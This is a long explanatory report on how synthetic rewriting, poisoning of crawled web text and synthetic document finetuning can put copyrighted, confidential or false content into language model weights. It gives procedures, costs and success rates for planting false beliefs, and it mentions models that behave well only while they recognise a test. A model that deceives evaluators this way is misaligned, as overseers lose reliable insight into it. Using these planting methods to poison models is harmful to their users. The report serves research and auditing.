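# Unauthorised, Confidential and Harmful Content in Language Model Weights: How Synthetic Training Data Puts It There and How It Is Detected and Removed

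## What it means for content to be in a model's weights

A language model is a computer program that calculates how a text is likely to continue. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, the largest models have more than a trillion weights, and developers train them on tens of trillions of words and word pieces.

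A trained model can recite passages from its training text, answer questions about training documents without access to them, and produce plans based on their claims, even though its weights contain no files, pages or sentences. This is a problem when the content should not be there, such as a novel used without its author's permission, a patient's record, or a false claim that somebody planted. Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text that another language model has written, often from a source document. The content of that document can then enter the weights in words its author never used.

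An invented memo makes the distinctions easier to follow. A fictional manufacturer, Orrin Pumps, sends it to its managers:

> Orrin Pumps will stop making the K4 valve on 30 June, because its seal cracks below −10 °C. Do not tell distributors before May.

### How training changes the weights

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose the text so far is "Orrin Pumps will stop making the K4 valve on 30". A model that has never processed the memo can do little better than spread the probability evenly over the eleven months that have a thirtieth day, so "June" gets about 1/11.

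The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that followed. Here it is −ln(1/11), or about 2.4. If the model had given "June" a probability of 0.9, the loss would be about 0.1. During training, software calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, changes the weight slightly in that direction, and moves on to the next batch of text. After enough passes over the memo, the model gives "June" a probability close to 1.

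Training on the memo slightly changes a great many weights instead of storing the memo in a separate place, and those same weights help to predict other texts. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect of this sharing in small models trained on biographies of invented people. Further training on new people quickly corrupted what the weights held about the earlier ones.

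Probabilities multiply along a text. For a passage of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

so any particular long passage is very improbable unless nearly every token in it gets a probability close to 1. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, give a sense of scale: fifty tokens at 90% each come out together about 0.5% of the time, and a hundred tokens about 0.003% of the time. When a model does output a long, distinctive passage that its prompt did not contain, they argue, the passage must be in the weights in some form, because it has nowhere else to come from.

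Data protection authorities in Hamburg and Denmark, by contrast, have contended that language models learn statistical relationships between tokens and do not store personal data in their weights, as *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) reports. Models memorise only some of their training data, and the authorities' description seems fair for much of the rest. But if a model can recite a passage, its weights store that passage in the form of statistical relationships.

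### Stages of training, and small add-ons

Training comes in stages that differ mostly in their data. Pretraining starts from random weights and uses an enormous general collection of text, much of it web pages. Continued pretraining trains an existing model further on the same next-word task with new text, such as a year of news or one company's archive. Finetuning uses a still smaller dataset, usually examples of the desired behaviour, such as questions paired with good answers. People use these names loosely. For example, researchers who plant facts in models often call it "finetuning" when they train on plain documents with the same loss as pretraining.

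Changing every weight of a large model is expensive. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, the adapter. Where the original model uses a matrix of weights $W$, the adapted one uses

$$W' = W + \gamma BA,$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling constant and $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a "rank" of 16, $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096, which makes about 131,000 numbers between them, under 1% of the original. The operator can store the adapter as a separate file and take it off again. Whatever training put only into the adapter then goes with it, unless someone has already merged the two.

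A small LoRA adapter can store only a limited amount. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested adapters trained on lists of fictional names and phone numbers. Recall dropped once the list grew past a certain length, and it dropped sooner at low ranks. Below that limit, LoRA loses little compared with full training. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), higher-rank adapters on a one-billion-parameter model matched or slightly beat full continued pretraining on questions about events before and after the model's original cutoff date. Putting a few documents into a model's weights therefore does not require the budget of a company that pretrains models.

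### Wording, facts and claims acted on

Suppose that the memo has been among a model's training texts. There are at least three different things the model might now hold.

The model might hold the memo's exact wording. Given "Orrin Pumps will stop making", it would then continue with the rest, word for word. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, test for this by giving the model the first part of a training passage and checking whether it generates the remainder exactly. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation, which is storing a piece of training text in the weights, from extraction, which is getting the model to output it. People often confuse the two, but not everything a model has memorised can be extracted. Short texts are also hard to test. Cooper gives 50 tokens,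 roughly 37 words, as the usual minimum for a convincing match, and the whole memo is shorter than that.

The model might instead hold the facts, and be able to give them however a question is worded. Zucchet and colleagues define knowledge as information abstracted from the form in which it appeared in training. To measure it, they keep some phrasings of a fact out of training, then compute the loss on only the tokens that carry the fact. For the memo, the test sentence might be "Customers can order the K4 until 30 June", which the model has never processed. Guessing from the calendar alone would give a loss of about 2.4 on "June". A loss well below that means that the model has learned the date and not merely the memo's phrasing.

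A model can memorise a text without learning its facts, or learn the facts without memorising the text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that models very often learn facts without memorising any document that contains them. They also saw the reverse when invented documents made up half or all of the training mix, instead of the 5% they settled on. Those models seemed to memorise the text verbatim without generalising from it.

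"In whatever wording" is an ideal, because a model's answers can change with the phrasing of the question. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrases of one question drew inconsistent answers, and tests recall of the same facts using different names for the same thing. A model might answer correctly about "the K4" but not about "Orrin's cold-water valve", so a single wrong answer is weak evidence that the fact is absent.

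The last possibility is that the model acts on the claim as true. Suppose an engineer asks it to pick a valve for a pumping station in northern Norway and mentions neither the memo nor the seal. If the model rules out the K4 because of the cold, it is using the claim as a premise. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, call this belief. They measure whether the claim carries over to indirectly related tasks, whether it survives challenge and self-criticism, and whether the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a text, resemble those for true statements. They planted the claim that cakes bake at 450 °F, when the usual figure is 350 °F. They then gave the model tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, and checked which temperature the answer assumed.

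Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found that a direct question does not settle whether a model acts on a claim. They trained eight models on a thousand false statements per target, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and trained matched copies on true ones. Each model then played a game in which it answered yes-or-no questions ("Is the capital of France one of these four cities?"), and a fixed rule turned seven answers into a choice among eight cards. When asked directly, the models trained on false statements preferred the false capital 95.8 to 100% of the time. In the game, their answers led to the false card only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than those of the copies trained on true statements.

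The smallest model plays badly even after truthful training, so its result is hard to interpret. But one nine-billion-parameter model reached the right card 99.4% of the time after truthful training, and reached the false card on only 2.7% of boards after false training. The direct probes resemble the training sentences much more than the game questions do, so the thousand statements may have taught the models the wording more than the fact it expresses.

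The mismatch also ran the other way. With half as many false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, yet those "clean" cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which its choice moved from the true capital to the false one. Tian and Rizoiu found something similar with real misinformation. Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires misreported police figures as more than 180 arson arrests. The police had reported 183 people facing legal action, 24 of them charged over deliberately lit fires. A model trained on the posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, against 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions. It repeated the story even where it no longer reproduced the number, so an auditor who asked only for the number would have passed the model.

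### What the content is, and who puts it there

Which of these matters most depends on the content. For a copyrighted novel, it is the wording. Kirchenbauer and colleagues treat verbatim memorisation, rather than memorisation of facts, as the main source of copyright risk. For confidential material, the facts matter more. Even if a model cannot recite the memo, it harms Orrin Pumps by giving a distributor the June date in March. With false content, the damage comes from what the model does with it. If the seal were sound and a rival had written the memo, the harm would lie in every recommendation that steered a buyer away from the K4. Harmful content can also be true, as with instructions for making a weapon, and in that case the facts themselves are dangerous.

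The developer is the most obvious party to have put the content in the weights, since it chooses the pretraining data. Cooper and colleagues studied books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles used to train several models.

A customer can also train content into a model's weights, usually from its own documents and for good reasons. The French company Mistral sells a service called *Forge* that offers to train models on a company's internal documents and code, generate extra training examples, and adapt models with LoRA. OpenAI, however, closed self-service finetuning to new organisations in May 2026, and on January 6, 2027 it will stop existing customers from starting new jobs. Anyone with the hardware can still finetune open-weight models.

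The third party is an outsider who has no access to the training and plants text where a developer's web crawler may pick it up. In January 2026 Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a campaign to sabotage AI models by feeding crawlers bad text. Developers discard most of what they crawl, so planted text may never reach the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds by inserting comments into saved copies of web pages and running them through the filters of an open training corpus. About 3.4% of crawled pages had comments. Of the inserted comments, 71.9% survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Planted comments could therefore get through on about 0.13% of crawled pages, roughly double Wikipedia's share of the corpus. That figure makes the generous assumption that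 the outsider can post wherever comments appear. Still, about one inserted comment in 25 survived both extraction and filtering, which is a lot for someone with no access to the training pipeline.

### When a model rewrites the text first

Now suppose somebody has a language model write fifty documents based on the memo and trains a model on those instead. One is a question-and-answer sheet: "How long can customers order the K4? Until the end of June." Another is a passage in a buyer's guide about seals in cold weather. None of them contains the memo's sentences. The trained model's loss on the facts still falls, but its loss on the memo's wording need not be noticeably lower than its loss on any other text about valves.

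*Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes data laundering, in which a model provider rewrites protected text, trains only on the rewrites, and can later claim never to have used the originals. This defeats the usual test for unauthorised use, which looks for unusually low loss on the original text. But people also rewrite documents simply because models learn better from the rewrites. When Back and colleagues trained adapters on fifteen recent research papers, summaries, rewrites and question-and-answer pairs all worked better than the raw text. An honest developer may therefore use much the same process as a launderer, and the finished model does not show which of them trained it.

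Rewriting also removes some kinds of planted text better than others. Graf and colleagues found that it removed the stranger kinds of attack, such as strings meant to trigger nonsense, but preserved about two thirds of planted claims. A claim in ordinary prose looks like the information a rewriting model is meant to keep.

### Weights and databases

Companies can also let a model use their documents without changing its weights, through retrieval-augmented generation. Software cuts the documents into short sections and stores each in a database with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software finds the sections whose numbers are closest to those of the question and adds them to the prompt. Germany's data protection authorities, who act jointly as the DSK, point out in their *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer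 KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025) that the database does not change the model, and that its contents, unlike what a model has learned, are easy to update and delete.

Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Echoes*, question how complete such a deletion is. No deleted record came back in their 270 trials on five database systems, so for practical purposes, deletion from the database works. They found that the remaining search results shifted afterwards and interpreted this as a lingering trace. But their measure would change even if deletion were perfect, because the deleted record had been the top result of five, while the record they deleted for comparison had not been among the five.

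If Orrin Pumps indexed the memo in a database and also finetuned a model on it, deleting the database record does not change the model. Content in the weights may also be harder to argue away. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that models trained to accept facts given in their prompts still abandoned those facts under sustained argument more readily than models that had the facts in their weights. The weights contain no record of the memo that Orrin can delete. Orrin can remove the adapter if the memo is only there, retrain the model without the memo, or try unlearning, which means changing the trained model to behave as if it had never learned the content.

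The questions that follow are practical. How much generated text does it take to teach a model one document, and when does a model begin to treat a false claim as true? Can a secret or a planted instruction pass through a rewriting model into text that appears not to contain it? How much protected text can an outsider extract, and do the weights count as a copy of it? Could Orrin Pumps show that a developer had trained on a rewritten version of its memo, and would marking the memo beforehand have helped? Can an auditor who doesn't know what to look for find such content by examining the model's internals? If somebody tries to remove the content, how could anyone check that it is gone?

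## How a few documents are turned into training data and learned

Training a model directly on a document is a poor way to teach it what the document contains. Models learn a well-known fact, such as the capital of France, from the many wordings in which it appears on the web, but Orrin's memo gives the K4's end date only once. *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a model needs hundreds to thousands of varied statements of each fact. This is partly because a model trained on "A is B" often cannot get from B back to A, a failure known as the reversal curse. For example, it might complete "The K4's seal cracks below" correctly but be unable to name the Orrin valve that fails in the cold.

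*Knowledge-Instruct* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write overviews, product catalogues and financial reports for 23 companies, which were invented so that no model could have been trained on information about them beforehand. The researchers then trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, directly on these documents. It correctly answered 4.2% of 690 questions about them. Adding knowledge to a model therefore usually begins with producing more text.

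### EntiGraph

Yang and colleagues' method, EntiGraph, uses a language model to write the varied texts that are missing. The operator first prompts the model to list the document's entities, meaning the important people, things and ideas in it. For the memo these might be Orrin Pumps, the K4 valve, the seal, −10 °C, 30 June and the distributors. Software then picks two or three entities and gives the model the document again, with a prompt to explain how they are related in it. "Seal" and "30 June" might yield a paragraph on how a design fault led to a withdrawal date, which the memo connects only through the valve. After many pairs and triplets, the operator continues pretraining on the resulting texts instead of on the document.

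Yang and colleagues tried this on 265 articles and short books, including science fiction and journalism, totalling 1.3 million tokens. They used GPT-4 to turn these into 455 million tokens, about 350 times as much text. They then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on two passes through the generated text, with some general text mixed in, and tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice questions without access to the originals. Its accuracy rose from 39.49% before this training to 56.22% after it. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. If the model knew some answers and guessed the rest, the share it knew rose from roughly 19% to 42%.

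Training on the original articles left accuracy at 38.15%, slightly below the original model's. Training on simple paraphrases helped, but less than training on the same amount of EntiGraph text, and the gap widened as the amount of text grew. The researchers stopped generating paraphrases at 38 million tokens, so the comparison does not extend to the full 455 million tokens of EntiGraph text. Retrieval raised the original model's accuracy to 60.35%. Training on EntiGraph text achieved about 80% of that improvement, and combining the two raised accuracy to 62.60%.

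GPT-4 is much stronger than the model being trained, so some of its knowledge might have entered the texts. To check, Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment using a small Llama model to generate the texts. Accuracy was lower at every dataset size but rose at the same rate, and it ended above the 51.30% that GPT-4 scored without the articles, so most of the gain must have come from the articles.

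The researchers also trained the EntiGraph model to follow instructions and asked it how dentistry in the United States had changed. Its answer drew on the collection's article on dentistry, although the question did not mention that article. Content that enters the weights this way can therefore reach users who have never heard of the source.

### Why more text helps less and less

Apart from errors, the generated texts add no information to the source. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that the texts rearrange the source's information. If one passage links A with B and another links B with C, a model trained on the source may never learn how A relates to C, but a generated text can state that link directly.

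A simplified example shows why the gains slow. A document with 100 entities has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. Suppose that each generated text covers one pair, drawn at random. After $t$ texts, the expected share of pairs covered is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{4950}\right)^{t}\approx 1-e^{-t/4950}.$$

If the number of texts equals the number of pairs, 4,950, the texts cover about 63% of the pairs, because many draws repeat a pair. Covering about 95% takes 15,000 texts. The first thousand texts cover about 900 pairs, while a thousand more after the 15,000th would add about 44.

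The full model starts from a source that states each possible link between two entities with a small probability $p$. A model in training memorises exactly the links it is given and infers nothing further. To write about entities $x$ and $y$, the generator looks for a chain of stated links leading from $x$ to $y$. If it finds one, the text links $x$ to $y$ and to everything along the way. If there is no chain, it writes nothing. The share of links that the trained model knows after $t$ texts is then approximately

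$$p + C\left(1-\sum_{k}\mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\right).$$

Here $C$ is the share of pairs that some chain connects. The sum sorts those pairs into groups, where $\mu(k)$ is the size of group $k$ and $a_k$ is the chance that a single text covers a given pair in it. Pairs that lie along many chains get covered early, and the rest take longer because each text is less likely to cover them. The curve first rises in a straight line, then gains roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in text, and finally flattens at a limit set by the source. If the source links each entity to three others on average, the limit for a large collection is about 88% of pairs.

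The formula fits the measured accuracies closely, but a curve with this many adjustable parameters could fit many different patterns. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy was still rising at 455 million tokens, so the plateau was a prediction. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) have since reported a similar plateau in *Synthetic Mixed Training*. They tested four existing recipes, including EntiGraph, with up to 700 million generated tokens, and all four levelled off below the accuracy of retrieval.

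### Active Reading

EntiGraph produces one kind of text, an analysis of how things are related. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges et al., 2025) presents a method, Active Reading, that lets the model choose what to write. A prompt asks the model how someone might study a particular document, and it proposes strategies such as putting events on a timeline, drawing an analogy or quizzing oneself. Further prompts tell it to apply each strategy to the document, and the results become training data. In a second version, the prompt also describes an upcoming test, such as a trivia contest, and the model generates likely questions before it proposes strategies.

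Lin and colleagues at Meta tested this on the 3,449 obscure trivia questions in the SimpleQA benchmark that had a Wikipedia article as a reference, and on FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' financial filings. Each kind of generated data came to about four billion words, and the model was again an eight-billion-parameter Llama. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training data | Wikipedia trivia | FinanceBench, all questions | FinanceBench, look-up questions only |
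|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 10.5 | 18.4 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 17.6 | 43.9 |
| Question-and-answer pairs | 47.9 | 17.2 | 44.2 |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3 | 26.8 | 66.2 |
| Active Reading, aimed at the test | 66.3 | 25.2 | 61.5 |
| None, but with the right document in the prompt | 65.9 | 44.4 | 84.7 |

On trivia, the trained model scored 66% from memory, as high as the untrained model scored with the article in its prompt. This is partly because small models are poor at using an article they are given, since a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 90.6% with it. On FinanceBench as a whole, Active Reading reached only about 26%. Many FinanceBench questions require calculation or reasoning, which a model can't necessarily do well with facts stored in its weights. The model did far better on these questions with the filing in its prompt.

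Lin and colleagues checked a hundred questions and found that the question-and-answer data covered slightly more of the answers than the Active Reading texts did, even though it taught the model less. Answer coverage therefore does not seem to explain Active Reading's advantage. The Active Reading texts were less repetitive, which fits the idea that variety helps a model learn, but this is only a correlation across a few methods.

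They then applied the method to all of Wikipedia, turning six million articles into one trillion tokens. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model, WikiExpert, on these tokens and an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. It scored 23.5% on the full SimpleQA benchmark, up from 7.3% and ahead of the 17.1% scored by a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. But a model the same size as WikiExpert had scored 66% on a much smaller collection, which suggests that a few documents are easier to learn than many. The two tests differ somewhat, but the researchers also saw this effect directly. When they added four and then sixteen times as many articles to the small collection, recall of the original ones fell substantially.

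### Single facts, and stronger methods from 2026

Knowledge-Instruct, a method from Ovadia and colleagues at Microsoft, breaks documents into facts instead of writing essays about them. A language model lists the entities in a document and extracts every fact about each, going back several times for any it missed. It rewrites each fact to name its subject, discards duplicates and paraphrases the rest. Simple templates then turn every paraphrase into a request and a reply. For example, when asked for a fact about the K4 valve, the trained model should reply that Orrin Pumps will stop making it on 30 June.

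On the 23 invented companies, training on the documents themselves gave 4.2%, rephrasing 17.7%, EntiGraph 53.5% and Knowledge-Instruct 81.8%. The comparison is a little unfair to EntiGraph, because its model did significantly better on the company questions before the further round of training it needed to follow instructions. Still, 81.8% is a high score for material that the model could not have learned from any other source. Catalogues and quarterly results are also much closer than short stories to what a company would want to keep private.

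By 2026, simpler methods worked as well as these. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly applied seven fixed prompts to 200 short Wikipedia passages, asking for things such as a case study, a list of implications or a conversation between two readers. The model being trained also wrote the text. Its accuracy on questions about the passages rose from 31.31% to 91.27%, against 91.38% for the original model when given the passages. On the articles that Yang and colleagues had used, the seven prompts led to slightly higher accuracy than EntiGraph, 57.03% against 56.22%, with a writing model that cost about a fiftieth as much to use as GPT-4.

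Tang and colleagues also examined SEAL, a method that trains the writing model itself, rewarding it when its texts lead to better answers. SEAL did best with small amounts of text but stalled at 74.23%. The writing model had come to produce nearly the same text each time.

Han and colleagues outperformed retrieval by training on equal amounts of documents and question-and-answer pairs. They suggest that the documents mostly supply facts, while the questions mostly teach the model to recall them. To test this, they paired documents about the short stories and articles with questions about unrelated medical records. The mixture still beat documents alone, so part of what the questions teach carries over between subjects. Questions about the same stories and articles worked better still. The best version, which also steered each generated document towards a particular question, reached 68.2%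 on that collection, against 65.3% for retrieval. Across two models and three sets of documents, one of them clinical, training beat retrieval in five of six cases.

AI models are now tested on writing such data. In one task of *AutoDataBench* (2026), one model must prepare examples that teach later facts to another, a 13-billion-parameter model pretrained only on text published before 1931. The test covers 1,000 facts, 100 from each decade from the 1930s to the 2020s.

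### How much text, and at what cost

How many restatements a model needs to learn a fact depends on how they are made. Ovadia and colleagues found that accuracy began to level off at about three paraphrases of each extracted fact. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) cites earlier work in which five were enough, but its own experiments used 200 to 300 short documents per invented entity to imitate how facts are scattered in real text. EntiGraph produced about 1.7 million tokens per article. The low figures come from methods that isolate a fact and restate it directly. A generated essay may leave out any particular fact, so it takes many essays to cover them all.

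Tang and colleagues' passages, at about 150 tokens each, are the most like Orrin's memo. Five rewrites per passage brought accuracy to 58.2%, 27 brought it to 70.7%, and 3,200 brought it to 91.27%. Fifty generated documents would therefore probably teach a model most of what is in the memo. A book needs far more text, and a small model needs more than a large one. Han and colleagues estimated that, to match retrieval, a 14-billion-parameter model would need about 100 times the original amount of text and a 1.7-billion-parameter model about 800 times.

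The computing cost is modest. Han and colleagues approximate it, in arithmetic operations, as

$$2MD + 6ND,$$

where $M$ is the number of parameters in the writing model, $N$ the number in the model being trained, and $D$ the number of generated tokens. Their largest run used a 70-billion-parameter writer, an eight-billion-parameter learner and 700 million tokens. That gives about $1.3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or 18.5 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, at its peak speed. The estimate is too low, because the formula counts one pass over the data and they made two, and because real jobs run well below peak speed. But even with both passes, at a fifth of the peak, the work would occupy one chip for about five days. Three quarters of the estimated cost is in the writing, so a smaller writer saves most of it.

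### The procedure works on any source

None of these steps depends on whether the source is licensed, confidential or true. The same prompt can be used to list the entities in a company's safety manual or in a stolen one. Researchers do instruct the writing model to stay close to the source. To check how well it did, Yang and colleagues drew 150 generated sentences at random and set aside the 53% that were matters of opinion. The source articles supported 94.4% of the rest. But this check only measures whether the generated text matches its source, so a rewrite that repeats a document's false claims would still pass.

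The test materials show the same thing. Ovadia and colleagues used companies that do not exist, and many of the texts Yang and colleagues used are science fiction. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) tested its training method on "parallel-universe" versions of wiki pages, which replace names, dates and figures with consistent alternatives that contradict what the model has already learned. The purpose was to measure whether new knowledge can overwrite old, which any legitimate update requires. Researchers have separately studied whether a model trained on false documents goes on to treat their claims as true.

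A commercial provider's refusal to rewrite material that looks stolen or dangerous would be a weak barrier, because the rewriting does not require a commercial model. In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on 117 recent news articles. They compared paraphrases by GPT-4o with paraphrases by the small model itself and found no significant difference. Lin and colleagues' eight-billion-parameter model even learned slightly better from its own texts than from those of a 70-billion-parameter model. These results also help a hospital or law firm that wants to train a model on its records without sending them to anyone else.

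EntiGraph also processes confidentiality instructions like any other text. It treats "distributors" and "May" in the memo's last sentence as two more entities to write about. The trained model may well learn that the withdrawal was secret, but nothing in the training would stop it from revealing the withdrawal.

### What the tests leave out: the wording

Nearly all these results are scores on factual questions, so they don't show whether the trained model can recite the source. For a hundred articles, Yang and colleagues did measure what share of the short runs of tokens in the generated training text also occurred in the original. In the EntiGraph texts, the share was 3.66% for runs of four tokens, 0.24% for eight and 0.00% for sixteen. For plain rephrasing, it was still 0.22% at sixteen.

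A rewritten corpus therefore gives a model little of the original wording to memorise. But 0.00% is a rounded figure. If those hundred articles had a proportionate share of the 455 million tokens, up to about 8,600 matching runs would still round to zero, so some famous lines could survive intact. The figure also covers only the training text, and Yang and colleagues did not report testing whether the trained model could recite an article. Some other experiments, such as that of Abonizio and colleagues, keep the originals in the training data, so the model can learn from their wording too.

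Han and colleagues found in early trials that models learned less when the generated texts left out information such as the story's title and author or the company's name. Anyone who wants good results therefore has a reason to keep the source's name in the training data. A model trained that way may answer questions that mention the document by name, which could help an auditor. Someone trying to hide the source could remove the names, but the model would be somewhat less accurate.

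### Forgetting and other damage

Further training can make a model worse at other things, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Ovadia and colleagues measured it after training a Llama model on a collection of news articles. The original model scored 77.6% on school mathematics problems. The score fell to 75.7% after Knowledge-Instruct, 67.1% after EntiGraph and 65.5% after training on the raw articles. Yet the average over nine general tests, which can hide a serious loss in one skill, barely fell for any method and rose for two, probably because the researchers had also added general instruction data.

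Training on new documents is especially likely to damage a model's ability to follow instructions. *DKL* (2026) notes that this ability usually has to be trained again afterwards, at considerable expense, and proposes a way around this. In Abonizio and colleagues' experiments, performance on seven unrelated tests rose slightly after a little training on the news articles, then tended to decline as the number of training tokens grew. Retrieval lowered scores on those tests more than most of the training methods did, because the software kept adding irrelevant news to the prompt, but this harm ends when the operator switches retrieval off.

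The usual defence is replay, which means mixing general text into the training data. Han and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both used about 10%. Replay can also help the model learn the new material, though nobody has a settled explanation for this. When Lin and colleagues trained on larger collections, they raised the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights, and this damaged abilities the model already had. Adding much more general text restored both those abilities and recall of the target documents, even though the model trained on those documents no more than before. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites a similar result by Kotha and Liang, in which replay made the target data up to about twice as effective.

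The writing model's mistakes also end up in the weights. In Yang and colleagues' sample, about four of the seventy checkable sentences had no support in the article, which is roughly one in forty of all the sentences in the sample. Yang and colleagues expected more errors with harder material, such as research papers. Training a model on rewritten patient records could therefore teach it false statements about real patients along with the true ones.

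When a model scores lower after training, that score alone cannot show whether training erased knowledge from the weights or only hid it. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites earlier findings that a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, can restore lost abilities.

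## Teaching a model false facts with generated documents

An ordinary model has learned nothing that contradicts Orrin's memo, because the K4 is new to it. Safety researchers have used generated documents to make a model act on claims that contradict what it already learned, which is harder. Their method, synthetic document finetuning (SDF), trains a model on thousands of documents that all treat one chosen claim as true.

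Researchers have practical reasons for making models believe false facts. A model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts, so researchers would like to make it believe it is not being tested. They also build "model organisms", models with a deliberate fault, to see whether auditors can find the fault. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* lists other uses, such as honeypots (situations that tempt a misaligned model into giving itself away) and replacing knowledge of dangerous subjects with plausible falsehoods. None of these uses works well if the model merely repeats the false claim when asked.

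### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Slocum and colleagues adapted a procedure that researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had published in April 2025. The procedure starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which a false claim is true. One of their false claims was that financial traders unconsciously favour prices in Fibonacci ratios. The description invents a discoverer, an analysis of 14 million trades and a hedge fund whose predictions improved by 23%. Such detail makes the claim more believable. It also answers questions that the claim alone leaves open, such as whether a year would still be the same length if gravity weakened with the cube of distance.

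A language model then lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It proposes specific documents of each kind, writes them, then criticises and revises them. Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents per claim, each about 500 tokens long. That cost roughly $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with a cheaper OpenAI model.

They trained a LoRA adapter for Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They included the web pages because a model trained only on the generated documents tends to bring up the planted subject where it doesn't belong. For example, a model trained on false news about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might mention the drug to someone who asked about careers in healthcare policy. To reduce this further, the researchers put a short marker at the start of each generated document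 and left the marker out of the loss. The model then learns to raise the subject after the marker, and raises it much less often without it.

Even so, the planted subject came up somewhat more often than in the original model. When asked whether it had any surprising beliefs, a model often stated the false claim. The generated documents used words of surprise far more than ordinary web pages do, which is probably why the question worked. Someone planting a claim in secret could avoid overusing such words.

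### Four grades of falsehood

Slocum and colleagues planted 24 claims, usually one per model, and sorted them by how badly they clash with what the model already knows.

| Grade | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in August 2022 (they voted against doing so) |
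| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The uprising against Syria's Assad regime in December 2024 failed |

In most tests, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer fitted the planted version or the true one. The researchers excluded ambiguous answers, so the results are shares of the remaining answers. The group of events after the cutoff is the least informative because the real events were surprising, and the original model often favoured the false version even before it was trained on the false documents.

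### The cake claim under questioning

The claim that cakes bake at 450 °F is a mild example from the egregious group, which also includes the claim that Western intelligence agencies faked the Berlin Wall. In the full version of the cake claim, professional bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract.

Slocum and colleagues ran a harder test than asking a direct question about baking. They planted the claim in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and told it to think critically. In one transcript, the model noted that 350 °F is the common advice, reasoned for nearly a thousand tokens and still chose 450 °F. Across six planted claims, the researchers tried four ways of making the model reason for longer, up to 1,200 tokens. None consistently reduced the model's acceptance of the claims, and the model changed its position partway through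 its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The researchers suspect that training for reasoning gives models little practice in questioning what they already accept.

A Fermi estimate, which is a rough calculation from a chain of assumptions, tests whether the planted claim has any effect when the question doesn't mention it. In the published example, the model estimates a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long the ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. The trained model assumed 450 °F. The judge was instructed that an estimate counted for neither version of the claim if it included neither a temperature nor any other detail specific to one version. Models with planted claims did well on these estimates in every group except the egregious one.

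In the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 spent four turns trying to persuade the trained model to give up its claim. For the cake claim, for example, it might ask why the crust doesn't burn before the middle is done. Models generally stuck to the subtle claims and the recent events, and often argued back with details from the invented description. The results were less consistent for egregious claims.

The debate seems to be a weaker test than it sounds, because in a published transcript about the Kansas vote, the opponent never mentioned that voters had rejected the amendment. It argued instead that a 52–48 win was too narrow to change the law so quickly. This was a poor argument, and the model answered it with a point about turnout in rural counties. Other tests were more direct. Slocum and colleagues confronted models with real facts that contradicted the planted claims, and the models usually found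 some vague way to reconcile the two. Models also stuck to planted claims that were subtle or about earlier events in scenarios where a wrong answer would cause real harm. A model that was only pretending to accept the claims gave them up much more often.

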